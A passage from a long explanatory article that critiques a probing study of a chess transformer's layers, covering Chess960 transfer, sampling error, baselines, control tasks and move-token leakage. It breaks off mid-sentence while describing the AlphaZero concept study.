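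L(v₁, b₁, v₂, b₂) = λ‖(v₁, b₁, v₂, b₂)‖₁ − (1/2B) Σᵢ [log S(Rᵢ⁺) + log(1 − S(Rᵢ⁻))]

The ReLU makes this probe nonlinear. It has 2,128 parameters, compared with 1,025 for the logistic probe. Although it has access to the whole board, its flexibility is limited because each token has the same weight in all 1,024 columns. The probe therefore can't use one value from the knight's square and a different value from the supporting pawn's square. A linear probe with a separate weight for every value of every token could do that, but it would need 80,896 weights.

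The sequence-aware probe can nevertheless reproduce any logistic probe exactly on a given set of positions:

1. Set v₁ to 1 for the move token and 0 for every other token, so that the blend is simply the move token's activation r.
2. Set every value in b₁ to a number C that is large enough to make all the values of r positive. The ReLU then changes nothing.
3. Use the logistic probe's weights v as v₂.
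4. Set b₂ to b minus C times the sum of the weights, which cancels the effect of adding C.

For the activation (2, −1) from the earlier example and C = 3, the input to the ReLU is (5, 2). The weighted sum is 1.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 8.5. Adding the new final bias, −2 − 3 × 2 = −8, gives 0.5, the same score as before.

In the study, the sequence-aware probe scored about 62% on knight outposts in standard chess, far below the logistic probe's 79.6%. The lower score must come from the fitting or the penalty, because the sequence-aware probe receives everything the logistic probe receives, and the construction shows that it could produce the same answers. Lomasov and colleagues instead suggest that information across the full sequence becomes "increasingly alien in its organization".

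There are several plausible causes. The sequence-aware loss multiplies v₁ by v₂, so it can have false minima where a search gets stuck, while the logistic loss has none. The additional parameters also give the probe more ways to overfit a small fitting set. Finally, the penalty applies to the extra biases, and in the example the L1 norm is 4 for the logistic probe and 17 for the copy. Smaller biases would reduce this difference, but a fit with the same λ might still not produce the copy.

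### More dimensions than examples

A straight line can separate three points on a sheet of paper however they are labeled yes or no, unless the points lie on one line. With four points this can fail, as the bishop example showed. In 1,024 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to 1,025 points however they are labeled, again apart from special arrangements.

If each position has a target of +1 or −1, requiring v·r + b to equal that target gives one equation per position. The 1,024 weights and the bias are 1,025 unknowns. If there are no more equations than unknowns, and no position's equation is a combination of the others, a solution exists for any choice of targets, even random ones.

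An STS theme has 100 positive examples. Even with the 500 positions from the other five themes and all 240 Chess960 positions as negatives, there are only 840 examples, fewer than the probe's 1,025 parameters. An unpenalised linear probe could therefore reach 100% accuracy on its fitting data at any layer, even with arbitrary labels. The L1 penalty limits this overfitting to a degree that depends on λ, so only accuracy on held-out positions is informative. A probe fitted to coin-toss labels would score around 50% on held-out positions, and researchers use similar tasks with arbitrary labels to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

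When there are only a few hundred positions, holding some out for testing leaves less data for fitting the probe. Lomasov and colleagues therefore use five-fold cross-validation, which uses every position for both fitting and testing, but never in the same run. With 100 positive and 100 negative examples, for instance, they would divide the 200 positions into five groups of 40, each with 20 of either kind. They would fit a probe on four groups and test it on the fifth, then repeat this until each group had been the test group once. The reported accuracy is the average of the five results.

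The test groups must play no part in any fitting decision. If the researcher tries ten values of λ and reports the one with the best average test score, the probe has been chosen partly on the test data and the score is slightly too high. Researchers usually avoid this by choosing λ with a further split inside the four fitting groups. For a ranking score, both positions in a test pair must come from the test group, because a pair is easier to rank if the probe was fitted on one of its positions.

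Accuracy measured on a small collection is imprecise, even with cross-validation. If a probe's true accuracy is 80%, the measured figure over 200 predictions has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. With 40 positive Chess960 examples and 40 negatives, the standard error rises to about 4.5 points. Both figures treat the predictions as independent, which is a little optimistic because each of the five probes is fitted on four groups of examples, and any two probes share three of those groups.

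## Accuracy by layer and by starting position in the 270-million-parameter model

Lomasov and colleagues presented their study in the Creative AI track of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. They fitted their three probes for each of the six concepts at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15, and repeated this in four tests with different collections of positions:

- The standard test uses STS positions for both fitting and testing.
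- The transfer test uses STS positions for fitting and Chess960 positions for testing.
- The combined test uses a mixture of the two collections for both purposes.
- The Chess960-only test uses Chess960 positions throughout.

Four layers, six concepts, three probes and four tests make 288 accuracy scores. Lomasov and colleagues plot these as curves, and they also print a table with one number for each concept, probe and test. These are the numbers for the standard and transfer tests, in per cent:

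| Concept | Concept vector, standard | Concept vector, transfer | Logistic, standard | Logistic, transfer | Sequence-aware, standard | Sequence-aware, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of a/b/c pawns | 83.29 | 76.53 | 76.99 | 72.50 | 63.44 | 56.18 |
| Advancement of f/g/h pawns | 84.60 | 75.83 | 77.24 | 70.41 | 65.34 | 59.24 |
| Centre control | 77.19 | 72.91 | 70.62 | 69.17 | 57.19 | 51.87 |
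| Knight outposts | 83.60 | 72.36 | 79.60 | 67.92 | 62.33 | 53.12 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.33 | 71.25 | 72.86 | 63.33 | 59.80 | 53.40 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.68 | 74.59 | 81.83 | 72.57 | 66.77 | 56.74 |

Pawn play in the centre has the highest score on standard chess, 85.68%. The study's abstract mentions accuracy of up to 85% and names centre control and knight outposts as examples, but knight outposts reach 83.60% and centre control only 77.19%. Centre control has the lowest standard-chess score with all three probes.

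The concept vector scores 4 to 7 points higher than logistic regression on all six concepts in the standard test. If its scores are the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, converting them to classification accuracy removes the lead on every concept, as it did for knight outposts.

### The layer profile

The probes are most accurate near the input. Logistic regression scores about 70 to 85% at layers 2 and 5, depending on the concept, and typically 50 to 65% at layer 15. The concept vector stays around 80 to 85% in the early layers for concepts that Lomasov and colleagues call well-defined. They find that accuracy falls by 15 to 30 percentage points from the early peak to layer 15 with all three probes, although the sequence-aware probe is more volatile and starts lower.

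In the standard test, accuracy declines smoothly across the layers, and the combined test shows a similar but smaller decline. In the transfer test, accuracy drops sharply at first and then levels off. In the Chess960-only test, it rises and falls erratically, which Lomasov and colleagues attribute to unstable representations in the network. A simpler explanation is that the collection has only 40 positive and 40 negative examples, which gives each point on the curve a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Chance alone could easily move accuracy by that much between layers.

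The decline in the standard test is too large to be explained by sampling error. If a probe scores 80% at an early layer and 60% at layer 15, each on 200 positions, the difference is more than four standard errors. It is less certain that the decline is smooth, because four measurements can't show whether accuracy falls gradually or all at once between layers 10 and 15. The curves also start too late to show how information about the board reaches the move token. The token contains none when it enters the network, so accuracy must rise before it falls, and most of that rise could be over by layer 2.

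Lomasov and colleagues single out pawn play in the centre, where the concept vector's accuracy in the transfer test drops from 75% at layer 2 to below 50% at layer 15. They write that the model "loses track of this fundamental concept". If the test positions were balanced, a score slightly below 50% is probably due to chance. The result shows that weights fitted to standard chess at layer 15 fail to detect this concept in Chess960, but weights fitted to Chess960 positions at the same layer might still detect it.

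Lomasov and colleagues do not say which layer the scores in their table come from. The table gives 74.59% for the concept, probe and test in this example, which matches the 75% at layer 2. The other scores also look like early-layer results, since layer 15 would lower an average over all four layers. The table therefore probably shows either layer 2 or the best layer for each entry.

If Lomasov and colleagues picked the best layer for each entry, the standard chess and Chess960 scores for one concept could come from different layers. Picking the highest of four noisy scores also tends to overstate accuracy, especially for the smaller Chess960 collection, so the true drop would be somewhat larger than the table suggests.

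### The argument from Chess960 to memorised patterns

Lomasov and colleagues take the lower transfer scores as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than a genuine understanding of concepts. Their argument has three premises:

1. Chess960 makes memorised openings useless, but the strategic concepts remain the same.
2. If the network represented a concept abstractly, a probe fitted on standard chess would recognise it equally well in Chess960.
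3. Recognition drops by 10 to 20% in Chess960.

They conclude that the network has mostly learned specific configurations that correlate with winning. They also note that accuracy falls even for centre control, although the centre is the same four squares in both games.

The third premise is the easiest to check. This table shows how many percentage points each probe loses between the standard and transfer tests, with the loss as a share of the standard score in brackets:

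| Concept | Concept vector | Logistic regression | Sequence-aware probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of a/b/c pawns | 6.76 (8.1%) | 4.49 (5.8%) | 7.26 (11.4%) |
| Advancement of f/g/h pawns | 8.77 (10.4%) | 6.83 (8.8%) | 6.10 (9.3%) |
| Centre control | 4.28 (5.5%) | 1.45 (2.1%) | 5.32 (9.3%) |
| Knight outposts | 11.24 (13.4%) | 11.68 (14.7%) | 9.21 (14.8%) |
| Open files and diagonals | 7.08 (9.0%) | 9.53 (13.1%) | 6.40 (10.7%) |
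| Pawn play in the centre | 11.09 (12.9%) | 9.26 (11.3%) | 10.03 (15.0%) |

The stated range of 10 to 20% is too high, whether it refers to percentage points or relative differences. The 18 differences range from 1.45 to 11.68 percentage points and average 7.6, with only four above 10. Ten of the 18 relative differences exceed 10%, but the largest is 15%.

The loss can also be measured against the lead over guessing. On knight outposts, logistic regression beats a 50% guess by 29.6 points in standard chess and by 17.9 points in Chess960, so it loses about 40% of its lead. Across the six concepts, the concept vector and logistic regression lose between 7% and 42% of their leads. The drop looks more serious by this measure, but well over half of what these two probes detect still carries over to Chess960. A network that had only memorised standard configurations should do worse than that.

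### How much of the drop could be luck

The largest drop in the table, for knight outposts under logistic regression, is a good test of how much sampling error could explain the results. Lomasov and colleagues don't state how many negative examples they used. If they used one for each positive example, the standard test would have had 200 positions and the transfer test 80.

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent positions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives:

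- standard test: √(0.796 × 0.204 / 200) = 2.8 percentage points
- transfer test: √(0.679 × 0.321 / 80) = 5.2 percentage points
- difference between them: √(2.8² + 5.2²) = 5.9 percentage points

The drop of 11.68 points is therefore about two standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 23 points. On the same assumptions, the drop of 1.45 points for centre control is only a quarter of its standard error, so it can't support the claim that the network confuses the abstract idea of centre control with particular configurations.

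Neither 79.60% of 200 nor 67.92% of 80 is a whole number of positions, so Lomasov and colleagues probably averaged several runs or used different test sizes. If they used every position from the other five concepts as a negative example, there were 600 standard and 240 Chess960 positions, and the drop for knight outposts is 3.4 standard errors. But a probe that always answered "absent" would then be right 83% of the time, which is higher than any of the logistic regression scores.

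The rows together are stronger evidence of a drop than any single row. Accuracy falls in all 18 comparisons. These aren't 18 separate findings, because the three probes use the same positions, but accuracy would rarely fall for all six concepts by chance. Under logistic regression, the average drop is 7.2 points, about three standard errors if the concepts are independent. They probably aren't entirely independent, since the same position may be a positive example for one concept and a negative example for another. A real drop of several points is still the most likely explanation, although its size for any one concept is very uncertain.

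### Three possible causes

Even a real drop in accuracy doesn't show that the network lacks the concept in Chess960, because the probe or the labels could have caused it.

The network may fail to represent the concept there. Its layers might have learned to detect outposts in a way that depends on the usual arrangement of the other pieces, so the same knight with the same pawn support produces a different activation when that arrangement changes. This is the explanation Lomasov and colleagues suggest.

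Alternatively, the network may represent the concept, but the probe's weights or threshold may not transfer. Suppose a probe's weighted sum in standard chess is usually about 3 with an outpost and about 1 without one, so a threshold of 2 separates the two groups. If the unfamiliar positions lower every sum by 1.5, the typical values become 1.5 and −0.5, both below the threshold. The probe then classifies almost every position as having no outpost, and its accuracy falls to about 50%, even though the groups are as far apart as before.

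A uniform shift like this would not affect a ranking score, so if Lomasov and colleagues scored the concept vector by ranking pairs, its average drop of 8.2 points must have another cause. The direction may also reflect a feature that occurs with the concept in the STS but not in Chess960.

The probes could use the network's preferred move to predict the STS label, because they read the token for that move and the labels are based on the best move. If the network finds the right knight move, the token is a strong clue that the position belongs to the knight theme. If the network plays worse in Chess960, it will find such moves less often and the clue will be less reliable, whether or not the network has recognised the outpost.

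The labels are another possible cause, since the Chess960 experts may have labelled boards rather than moves. Random labelling errors alone could explain the fall in logistic regression accuracy on knight outposts, from 79.60% to 67.92%, only if about 20% of the Chess960 labels were wrong, on top of any errors in the STS. That would be a high error rate for strong players labelling clear examples, but a different definition of the concept could easily affect one position in five.

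The combined and Chess960-only tests help to separate these causes, although not decisively. Their scores, in per cent, are:

| Concept | Concept vector, combined | Concept vector, Chess960 only | Logistic, combined | Logistic, Chess960 only | Sequence-aware, combined | Sequence-aware, Chess960 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of a/b/c pawns | 82.71 | 74.20 | 75.37 | 72.22 | 67.86 | 62.76 |
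| Advancement of f/g/h pawns | 83.85 | 68.65 | 77.81 | 62.90 | 65.61 | 61.38 |
| Centre control | 82.81 | 74.60 | 72.52 | 65.87 | 59.56 | 56.48 |
| Knight outposts | 82.18 | 72.49 | 78.14 | 58.86 | 62.35 | 56.02 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.32 | 65.61 | 65.91 | 61.44 | 59.40 | 58.00 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 86.92 | 76.46 | 82.66 | 70.37 | 69.77 | 62.57 |

Fitting new weights on Chess960 lowers the logistic regression score on all six concepts. It lowers the concept vector score on three concepts and raises it on the other three. Refitting should have solved the problem if the only cause were that weights from standard chess don't transfer. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that Chess960 positions are inherently harder for the network to parse.

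Having fewer examples could produce the same result. In the Chess960-only test, five-fold cross-validation leaves only 32 positive examples for fitting more than 1,000 weights, whereas the transfer test can use up to 100. A fair comparison would use only 40 STS positions per concept and measure how far the standard score falls, but Lomasov and colleagues don't report one.

The sequence-aware probe, by contrast, scores higher on all six concepts when fitted on Chess960 than when fitted on standard chess, despite having fewer examples. Its standard-chess weights therefore probably transfer badly, or the labels mean something different in Chess960. Neither explanation would show that the network has lost the concepts.

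The combined test suggests that one set of weights can work for both games. If adding Chess960 positions to the fitting data made no difference, the combined score would be an average of the standard and transfer scores, weighted 100 to 40 by the sizes of the two collections. For knight outposts under logistic regression, this average is 76.3%, but the actual score is 78.14%. The actual score is higher than the average in 16 of the 18 cases. This would be surprising if the network didn't represent the concepts in Chess960 at all, or if the two sets of labels flatly contradicted each other. But 12 of the 16 improvements are smaller than four points, and some of the gain may come from having more data.

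A better experiment would take thousands of positions from both games and use a rule to label them, such as the three-condition rule for knight outposts. The three causes make different predictions:

| Cause of the drop | Fit a new probe on many Chess960 positions with the experts' type of label | Label both games with the same rule and repeat the transfer test |
|---|---|---|
| The network doesn't represent the concept in Chess960 | accuracy stays low | the drop remains |
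| The probe's weights or threshold don't transfer | accuracy recovers | the drop remains |
| The two label sets differ | accuracy recovers | the drop disappears |

### Whether the network memorised openings

The first premise assumes that the network had memorised openings. Ruoss and colleagues, who trained it, consider this unlikely because they removed duplicate positions from the training data, so the starting position and common openings appeared only a handful of times. They also trained a smaller network on positions sampled as often as they occur in real games, which repeats common openings. This reduced the share of puzzles it solved from 83.3% to 49.9%.

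Recalling individual positions would not help much with the STS. Ruoss and colleagues found that 14.7% of the positions in a test set of ordinary games also appear in the training data, mostly positions from the very beginning of a game. In position 71 of the STS knight theme, both sides have castled and each has lost a knight. The network was trained on online games from a single month, which are unlikely to include this exact position.

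*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with games in its case study becoming new after move nine. The paper tests language models on three increasingly unfamiliar kinds of position: those close to the starting position, those reached by ten random moves for each side, and those with ten pieces per side placed at random. Probing researchers could do the same to check whether accuracy declines steadily as positions become less familiar. Comparing standard chess with Chess960 gives only two points, and differences between the collections can easily distort the comparison.

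Lomasov and colleagues may mean something looser than recalling whole positions, since they write about configurations that correlate with winning. But a knight outpost is itself such a configuration. To distinguish a memorised pattern from a concept, one would have to specify what else on the board can change before the network stops recognising it.

One version of the memorisation account holds that the network depends on familiar piece placement. If so, accuracy should drop most in Chess960 for concepts about pieces and least for concepts about pawns, which start on their usual squares. The results for knight outposts fit this prediction. But centre control, which in the STS is about pieces, has the smallest drop with every probe, while pawn play in the centre loses 9 to 11 points. The standard errors are about 6 points, so these differences may be due to chance, but they don't support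 the memorisation account.

Tests of actual play provide better evidence of opening habits. Mészáros and colleagues gave their own 270-million-parameter network the 959 Chess960 starting positions that differ from the normal one. It opened with d2d4 or c2c4 in 695 of them (72%). Stockfish chose one of these moves in only 28% and varied its choices much more. The network's move matched Stockfish's first choice in 23% of the starting positions, compared with 56% of ordinary test positions. Part of this gap exists because a starting position usually has several good moves, but the repeated d2d4 and c2c4 suggest that the network's choice of move depends too little on where the pieces are.

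The same network has clearly learned the rules well enough to apply them from other starting positions. In tournament games, 99.92% of its moves were legal in standard chess and 99.36% in Chess960. Its score against the weakened versions of Stockfish fell much more, from 61% in standard chess to 36% in Chess960, counting a draw as half a win.

The model's Lichess ratings in standard chess and Chess960 were almost equal, but its opponents' average rating was 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960. Humans were the opponents in 14% of the standard games and 57% of the Chess960 games. The model's 30% score in Chess960 against opponents with an average rating of 2041 would normally indicate a rating of nearly 1900, not the reported 1571. The opponents' strength must have varied widely, or the rating had not settled after 100 games. This is another reason to trust the tournament, where the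 model faced the same opponents in both forms of chess.

Weaker play in Chess960 is poor evidence that a network represents outposts or centre control less accurately there. Choosing a good move also requires weighing these features against everything else on the board, and a network can do this badly in an unfamiliar position even if it has identified every outpost correctly.

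## What a probe's accuracy should be compared with

Logistic regression detected knight outposts in standard chess with 79.6% accuracy. That figure should be compared with the accuracy of a probe that doesn't use the network's activations, such as one trained only on the text of the position. If the text-only probe scored 60%, the network's layers would have made the concept much easier to read, but if it scored 79%, they would have made it hardly any easier. Researchers use such scores as baselines, each to rule out a different trivial explanation for a probe's accuracy.

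### Chance

A probe's accuracy should be compared with 50% when the test positions are balanced, since that is how often guessing is right. When the concept is rare, it should be compared with the higher score from always answering "absent". A probe that beats the baseline has found some pattern that correlates with the labels, but that pattern may not be the concept itself.

With a few hundred positions, a probe can also beat 50% by luck. A researcher can measure this by shuffling the labels of the positions used for fitting, then fitting and scoring new "null" probes. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) counts a probe as successful only if it beats such null probes by a statistically significant margin of at least 5%. By that standard, a chess probe that scored 53% at layer 15 would fail.

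### What the input gives away

A researcher can also fit a probe to the raw input. This could be a list of 768 yes-or-no values, one for each combination of square, piece type and colour, together with the candidate move. If this probe does as well as one fitted to layer 5, there is no evidence that the first five layers have made the concept easier to read. A similar baseline uses the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. The embeddings of the 64 board tokens describe the position, but the move token's embedding contains only the move.

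Inputs can reveal labels in ways the makers of a dataset didn't intend. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tested 15 datasets of the kind used to check whether language models are truthful. On one of them, a classifier given only six superficial features of the text ranked 97.3% of random pairs correctly. A probe could do very well on that dataset even if the network had no information about what is true.

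*Structured but Silent* (2026) provides an example of a convincing result. It probes the language model Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a request calls for, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes were 79% accurate, while three classifiers that saw only the text reached about 62%. The chess probe's accuracy is similar, at 79.6%, but without a text-only score for comparison, there is no way to tell how much of that accuracy comes from the network.

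Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two reference points for every probe. The floor is what simple inputs already predict, and the ceiling is the best that anyone could predict from the full input. The useful number is how far the probe gets from one to the other:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tried this on a transformer that combines the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. The scores are R², the share of a quantity's variation that a probe explains. On an unfamiliar kind of data, the probe's score for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The floor also rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe recovered 0.78 of the range between them on the familiar data and 0.82 on the unfamiliar data. The score fell because the data had become less informative, not because the representation was worse,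 and the network used the remaining information just as well.

Less consistent labels could also explain why accuracy is lower in Chess960 than in standard chess, since they would reduce the highest accuracy a probe can reach. When a rule computes the labels, that maximum is 100% in both games.

### An untrained network

Another baseline is a network with the same architecture but random parameters. It has learned nothing, but its layers still mix the input in complicated ways that a probe may be able to use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a simple probe on the activations of a randomly initialised BERT, a language model, that predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive or negative. The paper recommends testing findings against randomised networks and reports that, for probes, this removes some false discoveries and makes many effects much smaller.

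In an untrained copy of the chess network, the move token would start with a random vector for its move, and attention with random weights would mix in information from the board. If a probe is more accurate on the trained network than on this copy, training has made the concept easier to read. Equal accuracy would mean that the score reflects the input and the architecture.

### Control tasks and selectivity

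A probe can also learn a task by itself, using the activations only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with meaningless labels. Their main task was to predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the language network ELMo. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used the same tag for that word in every sentence. No network could have learned these tags in training, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

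They define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on the random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe was 97.3% accurate on parts of speech but 92.8% accurate on the random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

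Hewitt and Liang also compared linear probes for parts of speech at two layers. Accuracy was lower at the second layer than at the first (96.6% against 97.2%), but selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). They attribute this to the first layer being closer to the input, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word and use memorisation as a shortcut.

A researcher could easily make the same measurement in chess by giving each of the 1,968 possible moves a random yes-or-no label, assigning each position the label of its move, and fitting a probe at each layer. If control accuracy fell along with concept accuracy from layer 2 to layer 15, part of the reported decline could be due to the move becoming harder for a probe to identify.

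*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike any real linguistic task because the best way to solve them is pure memorisation. They differ from chess concepts in a similar way. A knight move from c3 to d5 can reach an outpost in one position and not in another, but its control label is always the same. Selectivity is therefore a poor measure of how much information a network holds about outposts. It is better suited to the narrower question of how much a probe can gain by memorising moves, and researchers still use it this way. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, found selectivity below 10% at one point in the network and cited this as support for its claim that the point holds no information specific to the answer.

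Lomasov and colleagues balanced the examples they used to fit their probes, so their scores can be compared with 50%. They report no results for probes on the raw input, the embeddings or an untrained network, and none for a control task.

### Probe accuracy and playing strength in Stockfish

*Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) tested whether a probe's accuracy shows how important a concept is to a chess engine. It compared accuracy with the concept's importance, which can be measured directly in chess.

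They worked with the small neural network that Stockfish 15.1 uses to evaluate positions. They chose six concepts, such as one side having a pair of bishops when the other doesn't, and included one they expected to be useless, exactly five pawns on dark squares. For each concept, they trained a new network on data from which they had removed every position containing it. Stockfish then played 9,000 games with each new network against the normal version.

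| Concept missing from training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

They then fitted a linear probe, a probe made of decision trees, and a small neural network to the network's second layer, using a million positions rather than the few hundred from the STS. Accuracy was highest for the queen concept and lowest for the five pawns, as one would hope. But accuracy was almost the same for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although losing the bishop pair lowered Elo by twice as many points.

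Pálsson and Björnsson also tried subtracting a baseline from the accuracy. This table shows how strongly each version correlates with the Elo loss:

| Probe | Accuracy alone | Minus accuracy on the network trained without the concept | Minus accuracy on an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

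They advise against judging a concept's importance by the accuracy of a linear probe. Where possible, they recommend using a more complex probe and comparing the result with a network that never saw the concept. However, six concepts are very few for such a conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.69 runs from about −0.3 to 0.96, so the differences between the columns could be due to chance.

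They also write that the untrained network was not helpful as a baseline, but that finding is about predicting importance. Comparison with an untrained network can still show whether training made a concept easier to read, which is the claim at issue in the study by Lomasov and colleagues.

The recommended comparison would be hard to repeat on the 270-million-parameter network. It would require retraining the network for every concept. Removing a concept from the 15.3 billion training examples would also require a rule that detects it, and the expert labels don't provide one.

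Another experiment supports the use of more complex probes. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a position from 768 numbers to 32 and then reconstruct it. As training went on, the linear probe's accuracy on the 32 numbers rose and then fell, even for something as simple as whether White has a queen. Yet the reconstructed position showed the queen more and more reliably. Because the network reconstructed the position from those 32 numbers alone, they must still have contained the information in a form that the linear probe couldn't recover. A layer of 1,024 numbers requires much less compression than one of 32, so the effect may be weaker in a large transformer.

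### What the move token gives away

One baseline matters most for the central study, because the single-token probes read the move token and the STS labels depend on the best move. Lomasov and colleagues write that they append the network's chosen move, but they label it "Best Move" in their diagram. The two should be the same in most STS positions.

A knight's move is recognisable from its start and end squares alone. Moving from c3 to d5, for example, means going one file sideways and two ranks up, which no other piece can do. A knight can jump in eight directions, and each direction has 42 starting squares from which it stays on the board, so 8 × 42 = 336 move tokens are enough on their own to identify the piece as a knight.

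All 100 best moves in swami's knight theme are on this list of 336. The network may not find every one, but a wrong choice is often another knight move. In the discussion under the announcement, a forum member reported that the engine Crafty missed four of the 100 answers in a quick test. It chose a different knight move in three of those four positions, so it moved a knight in 99 of the 100.

A rule that labels a move "knight outpost" whenever a knight moves, without using the board position, would get all the positive examples right. It would be wrong only on negative examples whose answer is also a knight move. If the negatives come equally from the other five themes, these mistakes can come only from centre control, which swami defines as posting a piece in the centre, with no pawn moves. Three of the other themes are about pawn moves, and open files and diagonals are lines for rooks,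 bishops and queens. Even if every centre-control answer were a knight move, the rule would be wrong on only a fifth of the negatives, and its accuracy would be 90%. Its actual accuracy is probably higher, since at least one of those answers is a bishop move.

Similar rules should work for the other themes. A rule for centre control could accept moves that end on d4, e4, d5 or e5. It would wrongly accept the 49 knight-theme answers that land there, so its accuracy would be at most about 95%. If it also wrongly accepted every answer from the theme of pawn play in the centre, it could still reach 85%. For the pawn themes, the file on which the move starts is a strong clue, although moves of the c-pawn and f-pawn could belong to more than one theme. These are estimates from the definitions, and counting the answers in all six lists would give exact figures.

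A good objection to this account is that if the move alone allows 90% accuracy or more, a probe that relied on it should do better than 79.6%. The early-layer scores of 70 to 85% might then show that the probes are imperfectly detecting something other than the move.

But the probe receives the move as a vector for one of 1,968 arbitrary token numbers, not as two squares, and it has to learn from at most 100 positive examples which of those vectors stand for knight moves. Training may have given knight moves similar vectors, but a linear probe still may not be able to separate them all from other moves with so few examples.

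A probe could still reach fairly high accuracy by memorising individual moves. The 100 answers in the knight theme contain only 53 different moves. The move from c3 to b5 occurs eight times and c3 to e4 seven times, and 67 positions share their move with at least one other. With five-fold cross-validation, the training folds would contain the same move for about 63 of the 100 positions. A probe that memorised those and guessed on the other 37 would be right on about 81% of the knight positions. Its accuracy on the negatives would depend on how often their moves repeat. The logistic probe's 79.6% is therefore consistent with memorisation but doesn't prove it.

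The scores are weak evidence for the leak. Centre control and open files have the lowest standard-chess scores with both single-token probes, and they are also the two themes whose answers involve several kinds of piece, which makes them harder to recognise from the move. The evidence is weak because two themes picked at random would match the lowest two scores one time in 15, and because these concepts may be vaguer than the rest. Knight outposts also lose the most accuracy in Chess960 with these probes. The leak could explain this if the Chess960 experts labelled knights that were already on outposts, since any piece could then make the best move.

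There seems to be no published test of this explanation, or any replication of the study that includes one.

### Tests that would settle it

The easiest test is to fit a classifier to only the move's starting and destination squares, using the same positions and the same five groups as for the probes. A researcher would also fit a linear probe to the move token's embedding. If either reached about 80% on knight outposts, explaining the early-layer result would not require a chess concept. If both stayed near 60%, most of the probe's lead over chance would have to come from what the layers add to the embedding.

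The way the researcher divides the positions can also expose memorisation. Ordinary cross-validation lets the same move appear in both the fitting and the test groups. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, faced a similar problem with language models, because activations from one chain of reasoning resemble each other. They kept all activations from a question in the same group. The chess equivalent is to keep all positions with the same move together. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends scoring the probe under both kinds of division and using the gap between the scores as a quick measure of leakage.

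A stronger test would compare knight moves that reach an outpost with knight moves that don't. Thousands of examples could be found in online games using the three-condition rule for outposts. Ideally, the two positions in each pair would have the same move, such as a knight going from c3 to d5, but a black pawn could chase the knight away in only one of them. The move token would then be identical in both, so a classifier that sees only the move would have to guess. Any accuracy above 50% must come from board information that the layers have brought to the token.

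It is also possible to keep the board and change the move. The network learned to evaluate every legal move in a position, so a weaker move is not an unusual input. Position 71 of the knight theme, where the best move takes a knight from c3 to the outpost on d5, works well for this. The knight could also go to b5, where Black can chase it away with the a-pawn, or White could move the queen from d1 to b3. What the probe answers in each case would depend on what it has learned to detect:

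| Move appended to position 71 | Probe detects an available outpost on the board | Probe detects any knight move | Probe detects a move to an outpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight from c3 to d5 | present | present | present |
| Knight from c3 to b5 | present | present | absent |
| Queen from d1 to b3 | present | absent | absent |

Repeating the comparison on a few hundred boards would answer the question, which a single position can't. The researcher could do this at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 with the probes already fitted there, to see whether they detect the same thing at every depth.

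## Where concepts appear in other chess networks

All six concepts in the study by Lomasov and colleagues are easiest to read near the input and fade in later layers. Studies of other chess networks have found profiles of three main shapes:

- early peak: accuracy is highest in the first layers and then falls
- late rise: accuracy keeps increasing and is highest in or near the last layer
- rise and plateau: accuracy increases over the first layers and then stays about level

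### How the AlphaZero study worked

Although AlphaZero was trained without human games, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether its network contains concepts that people use in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). They published a revised version in a journal under the same title in 2022. Several later studies of chess networks follow their method.

AlphaZero's network is convolutional, not a transformer. Each of its 20 layers holds 16,384 numbers, 256 for each square. A convolution updates a square from its own numbers and those of its immediate neighbours, so information needs several layers to cross the board, but attention can connect any two squares in a single layer. AlphaZero's layers add their changes to a running total, much like a transformer's residual stream. After layer 20, the network splits into a policy head, which gives each move a probability,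 and a value head, which predicts the result of the game.

McGrath and colleagues probed for 93 values from Stockfish 8's evaluation function and 116 concepts that they programmed themselves, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once. They took positions from 100,000 recorded games. They fitted each probe on about 50,000 to 100,000 positions and tested it on a separate set of 30,000. They used linear regression for numerical concepts and logistic regression for yes-or-no concepts, both with an L1 penalty whose strength they chose using a separate set of positions.

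They fitted a new probe for each concept at every layer, and did the same for copies of the network saved at different stages of training. The results for one concept form a "what-when-where plot", with depth on one axis and training time on the other. The plotted score is R² for numerical concepts. For yes-or-no concepts it is

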